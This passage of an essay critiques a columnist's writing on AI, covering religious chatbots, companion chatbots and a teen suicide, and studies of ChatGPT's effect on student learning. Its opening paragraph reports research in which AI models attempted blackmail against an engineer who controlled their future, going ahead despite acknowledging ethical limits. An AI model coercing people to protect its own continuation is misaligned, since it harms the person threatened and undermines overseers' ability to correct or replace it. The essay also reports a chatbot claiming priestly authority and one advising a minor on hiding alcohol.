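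Biles asks whether AI systems will continue to "spout off insanities", as if the blackmail attempt were the same kind of error as the Kenya mistake. But attempting blackmail is different from making a false or nonsensical statement. The model had to connect the affair with the engineer's power over its future and work out what the engineer would want to hide. Anthropic found that models acknowledged the ethical constraints and went ahead anyway. If this is a failure of understanding, it is a different kind from the one in Google's feature, and more worrying because it depends on competence.

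His practical conclusion is sounder, because a company's duty to test a dangerous product doesn't depend on whether the product has a mind. He suspects that companies may claim not to know how their products work to avoid accountability, and asks whether the law should hold them responsible.

### Religious chatbots

Biles had considered chatbots as advisers well before this, in *"Bible GPT" For All Your Big Religious Questions* (2023), for which he explored the site of a chatbot for Christians. He thought it could be quite helpful for organising newsletters, drafting church memos and even outlining sermons. But he objected to its promise of "theologically accurate" answers, asking whether they would be accurate for a Catholic or for a Southern Baptist. He advised readers to take their doubts to people who would listen with respect and build a relationship with them, which he said AI will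 never be able to do.

The question about denominations is a good one, though it applies to any pastor or commentary that claims to speak for Christians in general. A chatbot can also make things up. Christianity Today warned that Bible chatbots might "hallucinate" heresies when people ask about things the Bible doesn't directly address. Religious chatbots have spread despite such warnings. Hundreds of thousands of people have used QuranGPT, according to Scientific American, which also lists Gita GPT, Buddhabot and a chatbot that imitates Martin Luther.

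An episode from April 2024 makes a stronger case for Biles's point about persons than he did. The organisation Catholic Answers launched a chatbot priest called Father Justin. America Magazine (2024) reported that when OSV News asked the chatbot whether it could forgive sins, it answered that as a Catholic priest it had that authority. In Catholic teaching, only an ordained priest can give absolution, so a program can't absolve anyone, even with the right words. Most religious questions don't depend on who answers them in this way, and a chatbot can explain, for example, what a church teaches about confession.

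### Companions and loneliness

The most serious case Biles has covered is the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando. Setzer died by suicide after months of intense conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. *The Tragic Case of Teen's Death and Character.AI* (2024) relies on The New York Times and The Verge. Biles says one tragedy doesn't justify universal judgments, but that companies like Character.AI have made something that "can harm the vulnerable". He also calls it naive to present chatbots as an antidote to loneliness, as Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer had done.

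Later reporting supports the claim about vulnerable people. Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, has heard from hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). People who contact a lawyer aren't a representative sample, so their number doesn't show how common the harm is. Mind Matters News had raised a similar concern in *You Too, Snapchat?* (2023), an unbylined article. It cited a Washington Post columnist's finding that Snapchat's chatbot would tell a user who claimed to be 15 how to mask the smell of alcohol.

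Biles traces part of the danger to mistaking machines for people. Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) recounts that Setzer had written in his journal about one character as though she were real. But people can become attached without making that mistake. People interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real, yet turned to it anyway. Reminding users that they are talking to software may therefore protect them less than Biles would hope.

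His remark about loneliness is more doubtful. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the benefit recurred over a week. Much of it depended on whether users felt heard, which is what Biles says a chatbot can't offer. He could rightly answer that feeling heard isn't the same as being heard, but the users still became less lonely.

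A week is too short to show how relying on a companion for years affects someone. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) suggested that heavy users may lose the ability to form close relationships, because talking to a chatbot takes no patience or compromise. That would fit Biles's worry, but it is hard to establish. Even if heavy users turned out to be lonelier than other people, that might be because lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot.

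A 2025 British survey of 750 people suggests that few people have replaced their friends with AI so far. Nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend, but only one in 50 had chosen an AI companion's company over a real person's (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025).

### A social network for bots

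In March 2026 Biles wrote *What is Meta Up To?* (2026), which draws on a BBC report that Meta had bought Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI programs exchange messages, including gossip about their owners. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, and didn't disclose the price.

Biles describes a tool from Anthropic that sends a team of AI agents to find bugs in code, and the article contains no errors like the one about Kenya. He wonders which jobs will become obsolete, a worry that makes sense only if the machines do the work well. He then wagers that "no computer system can generate" a soul. The word "wager" is more modest than his flat statements in 2023 about what AI would never do. The posts on Moltbook can't show whether he is right, because bots could post the same gossip with or without souls.

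## 2023 to 2026: ChatGPT in schools and student writing

Biles first wrote about ChatGPT in education in January 2023, two years before he described its effects on his own classes. In *Students Depend on ChatGPT for Final Exams*, he relays a report that a College of Staten Island student used the bot on two final exams and "got As on both". The student said half his class had used it.

Biles contrasts this with a test by Adam Ellwanger, a professor of rhetoric at the University of Houston-Downtown. Ellwanger gave an essay prompt to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT, and graded the result as he would a student's work. The model finished in about five seconds, and its grammar and syntax were excellent. But Ellwanger found that the essay only summarized other people's claims and made no argument of its own, and he called it "a book report".

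One essay from one early model is a small test, and Ellwanger expected chatbots to become a total shortcut soon. His verdict also seems inconsistent with the As from Staten Island, but if a book report can earn an A on that exam, the exam didn't measure students' ability to argue.

Ellwanger's other objection has held up much better. He said that the only way to become a better writer is to write, which remains true however good a chatbot's essays get. Teachers assign freshman essays to give students practice in writing, so a better chatbot only makes it more tempting to skip that practice.

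### Cheating and learning

Later that month, in *What Students Lose by Embracing Easy Tech Like ChatGPT*, Biles asked how using ChatGPT as a shortcut affects a student's character. He worried that students who hand in a bot's work would carry the habit into their jobs and marriages. He cited Socrates, who thought that writing would weaken people's memories, and argued that we lose something with every technology. With Google Maps, he argued, we lose the ability to get to Wal-Mart unaided, and with ChatGPT, students will lose the ability "to articulate, argue, express, and think".

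The example of Socrates can be used to argue for or against ChatGPT. Writing may well have weakened memory, but Biles loves writing and now teaches it as a way of learning to think. A tool can take over one mental skill and leave more room for another. The example can't show whether ChatGPT does this, because that depends on what students do with the effort they save.

The article also conflates the harm of deceiving a teacher with the harm of failing to learn. A student who submits a chatbot's essay as her own deceives her teacher, even if she already knows the material. If the teacher allows chatbots, she deceives nobody but may still learn nothing. Biles's argument about honesty covers only the deception, and his worry about weakened minds would remain even if a college changed its rules to allow chatbots.

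### Writing as thinking

By March 2025 Biles had been teaching writing classes for some months. In *No End in Sight for AI’s Invasion into Higher Education* he reports that AI detectors fail to identify fake papers, but that "a good handful" of students still want to learn and do their own work. He thinks it is vital to teach students to write well because "writing is distilled thought", and in one heading he denies any difference between writing and thinking.

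Taken literally, the heading is false, since Socrates left no writings and Biles had himself praised the oral cultures that kept their knowledge in their heads. His argument needs only the weaker, more plausible claim that composing an essay makes people do thinking they would otherwise skip. The student has to choose a claim, put the reasons in order, and notice when one of them doesn't support the claim. A chatbot that drafts the essay takes over those steps, but one that explains a difficult article before the student starts drafting leaves them to her. So if Biles is right about writing, he has a good argument against machine drafting but a much weaker one against chatbots in general.

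Biles favors a return to pen and paper where possible. He cites Cody Weaver, a philosophy professor at Oklahoma City University who has moved many writing assignments into class and prohibits laptops there. Writing in class this way prevents students from using chatbots, but it also rules out research and the days of revision in which much of the thinking happens. Biles doesn't think it is enough. He says the deeper remedy is to make students want to learn, an idea he shares with Alan Noble, an English professor at Oklahoma Baptist University.

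### How well AI detectors work

The complaint about detectors may no longer apply to the best ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors and found that one, Pangram, almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text, even when "humanizer" tools had disguised the AI text. Contractor and Reyes (2026) cite this result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, for which they used Pangram on essays by 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont.

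Contractor and Reyes forbade one group of students to use AI and had proctors watch them. Only 2% of the group later admitted using it, but Pangram classified 12.8% of the group's text as AI-generated. Contractor and Reyes suggest a mixture of secret use, false positives, and students who naturally write like a chatbot. A week later, the same students wrote without any outside resources, and Pangram still flagged 4% of their text.

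These figures are shares of text, so we can't use them to work out how many honest students a teacher would have accused. But if a teacher has 100 students who each write five essays a term, a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of honest essays will make up to five of them look like cheating. A college writing professor in Mind Matters' *Are Colleges Beyond Saving?* (2025) says his or her greatest fear is unjustly accusing a hardworking student. A detector score is a reason to talk to the student or ask for earlier drafts, not proof of cheating.

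Weak detection also limits what Biles can claim about his own students. In *Does AI Expose Colleges’ Underlying Problem?* (2025), written as he finished grading final papers that May, he calls AI plagiarism "pervasive". He found multiple cases himself, and a teacher can recognize some without software. But if fake papers are hard to identify, no one can count them accurately, and the true number could be higher or lower than he thinks.

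### Why students take the shortcut

In the same article, Biles draws on John Warner, who wrote *Why They Can't Write*, to explain why students turn to ChatGPT. Warner blames a "transactional model" of school, in which students learn to get good grades to get into college, to do well there to get a job, and to get a well-paid job to be secure. Because the reward always lies in the future, they never have a reason to care about the essay in front of them, and ChatGPT is an efficient way to finish it.

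Biles agrees, and he also agrees with Noble's prediction that students who want wisdom will seek out colleges that still make them write their own papers. He adds that people who let AI "think" for them won't have the work ethic, skill or wisdom to offer anything of value.

The economists Contractor and Reyes reach a similar diagnosis. They point out that students who see college mainly as a way to signal ability to employers have less reason to use AI for learning. Grade inflation makes this worse because it weakens the link between effort and grades, which gives students a reason to automate coursework and spend the time on extracurricular activities. If that is right, a ban on chatbots might get these students to write their own essays, but it would not make them care about the work.

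### The MIT study

In June 2025, Biles's *MIT Study Associates ChatGPT Use with Cognitive Trouble* reported that researchers had linked dependence on ChatGPT to memory loss and "cognitive decline". Biles believed this gave scientific support to his criticism of the tool, which he said isn't making us smarter but is "doing quite the opposite to us".

The research was *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. They recruited people from five universities around Boston and reported on 54 of them, in three groups of 18. Each participant had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, the American college admission test, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI answers, and the third wrote unaided. Participants did this three times over four months, on a new topic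 each time.

Participants wrote while wearing a headset with 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up tiny voltage changes on the scalp. The researchers used these signals to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity at one electrode predicted activity at another. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Education Week (2025) reported that in interviews after the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group (83%) couldn't quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two (11%) in each of the other groups. By the third session, according to Kosmyna and colleagues, the ChatGPT essays were mostly copied and pasted.

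Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written alone used it. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the unaided group had reached by its later sessions. The people who first used ChatGPT after writing three essays on their own remembered their work well and showed higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had shown.

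Biles accurately quotes a long passage from the abstract, but his summary goes well beyond it. To show that ChatGPT made people decline, the researchers would have needed to measure the same skills before and after, and they didn't. They mostly measured people's brain activity while a machine did part of a task, and lower activity under those conditions doesn't mean that people's abilities have declined.

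The fourth session comes closest to testing for a lasting effect, and its mixed results do not clearly show cognitive decline. The former ChatGPT users had lower connectivity than the practiced unaided writers, but higher connectivity than those writers had in their first session. Human teachers also gave the former ChatGPT users' unaided essays good scores, though the essays reused phrases typical of ChatGPT.

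Biles leaves out the study's size and all its limits. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" when asked whether language models are making us "dumber", and ask journalists to avoid words like "harm" and "damage". On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they say they tested a small group from one area with one chatbot on one kind of task. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can also indicate inefficient thinking or overload.

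His alarm had some basis in the full paper, however. Its abstract includes the phrase "a likely decrease in learning skills", where the website has the milder "potential changes".

Other researchers are more critical of the study than its authors are. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. At the usual threshold, about one test in 20 will look significant even when there is no real effect. The original paper also gives opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

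Stanković and colleagues make the more basic point that if handing work to a tool creates a mental debt, the search group should have shown some of it, yet that group quoted its essays as well as the group without tools did. One could answer that searchers still had to compose their own sentences. That answer would help Biles, because the group that failed to remember its essays was then the one that hadn't really written them, which fits the weaker version of his claim about writing. But reciting a sentence is a poor measure of understanding, so the quoting result supports him only a little.

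### A test of what students learned

Contractor and Reyes measured learning directly. In spring 2025 they gave the Middlebury students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

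Students who had been free to use AI did better on both tests. Students without AI averaged 56.3% on the first test, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. On the second test, a week later, it added 5.1 points. Each gain is about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 61st percentile. The AI group's essays were not clearly better while the students had the chatbot, but a week later, when they wrote without it, their essays scored higher for style and relevance to the question.

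AI access didn't change how long students worked, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Here at least, the effort they saved went into something useful, which counts against Biles's claim that AI "undercuts" the goal of learning.

The results differed by how students used the chatbot. From the chat logs, the researchers classed 49% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work. The table gives the effect for each group in standard deviations, compared with students who had no AI.

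| Outcome | Used AI to help them work | Had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| First test | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| First essay, with AI | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Test a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |

The students who had the chatbot write for them handed in much better essays, but their advantage in writing was gone a week later. This result illustrates Biles's argument well. However, the random draw decided only who had access to the chatbot, and students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in diligence to begin with. The groups were also small, and all the essay differences in the table except the +0.54 could easily be due to chance.

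The experiment also separates cheating from learning, which Biles did not do. Access to AI raised the share of students who broke the rules on the first test by 12.6 percentage points, from about 5%. The researchers roughly estimate that this cheating could explain at most a third of the gain in scores on that test, which suggests that students also learned somewhat more.

The findings may not generalize far, because Middlebury students are strong academically and the weakest quarter of them gained almost nothing. The session also kept study time nearly constant, whereas many students use AI to spend less time on an assignment. Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

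Other trials they review found lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey plain GPT-4 for math practice. The students solved more practice problems, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than other students on an exam without it. Strömberg and colleagues found higher homework scores and lower exam results, with the losses mostly among students who seemed to be outsourcing their homework. Across 13 earlier experiments, the average effect was a positive 0.18 standard deviations, but losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the student. Biles's warning is right about that kind of use, but he rarely considers other kinds.

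### What students do when teachers allow AI

How much this matters depends on how many students let AI write for them when they can. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, studied six introductory writing classes at Boston University. The instructors gave all students a paid ChatGPT subscription, taught them to check its sources and look for bias, and let them submit work that was up to half AI-generated if they put the AI text in blue.

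Students used far less than the limit. Petrova (2026), in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*, reports that only 8.2% of the text in the 50 papers was blue and that more than half of the students included none. Of 290 requests to the chatbot, 18.6% were for new text, about a quarter were for revisions, such as a shorter sentence or a different tone, and many others were for explanations.

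However, the students volunteered their papers after the course, and 39 of the 89 enrolled did not. Those who relied most on the chatbot had the most reason not to share their work. The blue text was also self-reported, and chat logs at Middlebury showed more drafting and editing than students admitted to. The 8.2% figure is therefore probably too low, but it is still far below what we would expect if students let a machine write everything unless somebody stopped them.

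The case for guided use is that teachers can steer students towards help with lasting benefits. Contractor and Reyes cite trials in which teacher-led practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and one in which guided study with AI worked better than unguided access. Madsen Hardy's team had no comparison class, so they can't say whether their lessons caused the restraint or improved anyone's writing.

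Many instructors already have roughly the right policy on AI. An analysis of more than 31,000 syllabuses at a Texas university, described in AM 920 The Answer's *Colleges face a choice*, found that they most often allowed AI for editing, study support and coding, and most often restricted it for drafting, revising and reasoning. A composition teacher could adopt that policy and keep everything Biles values about writing. Enforcing it is harder, since a student alone at home can go from asking for an explanation to asking for a paragraph in seconds. Regular in-class writing, like Weaver's, would help by showing what students can do without AI.

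### Advertisements and graduation speeches

Biles extended the argument to adults in December 2025. *New ChatGPT Ads Assume People Can’t Think for Themselves* (2025) is about commercials in which people use the chatbot to design a workout, invent a recipe or plan a weekend with a sister. He accepts that AI is useful in some areas, but thinks the ads present thinking as a chore to hand over to AI, and warns that people who depend on it too much may find they "can't function without it".

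Few people would lose much by getting a recipe from a machine, since they have long got them from books. Planning a trip for a sister is a better example. Biles says that the person planning it ought to know what she would like, so working it out is part of the affection. A student essay is similar, and differs from a shopping list, because doing the work matters more than the product. Biles doesn't state this test, which would allow a great many uses of ChatGPT.

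By May 2026 he had found young people who seemed to agree with him. *AI Got Booed Off the Stage* (2026) describes graduating students who booed commencement speakers for praising AI, including the executive Gloria Caulfield, who called it "the next industrial revolution". He mentions the usual explanation, fear about jobs, and cites a Gallup poll in which 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 said it was a good time to find work locally, down from 75% in 2022. But he suspects many students are also "pining for a simpler, less anxious way of life", as he often has.

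One of the students who booed, a digital media major named Wargo, gave a more practical reason. She told a reporter that praising AI to a class worried about jobs was "a little bit tone deaf", according to Fortune (2026). She had applied for around 30 jobs without success. Many of the listings asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", and she didn't know what that meant, because most of her classes had banned AI. Biles had written a year earlier that communicating well beats mere proficiency with AI systems. That may be true over a career, but it doesn't help a graduate when employers ask for both.
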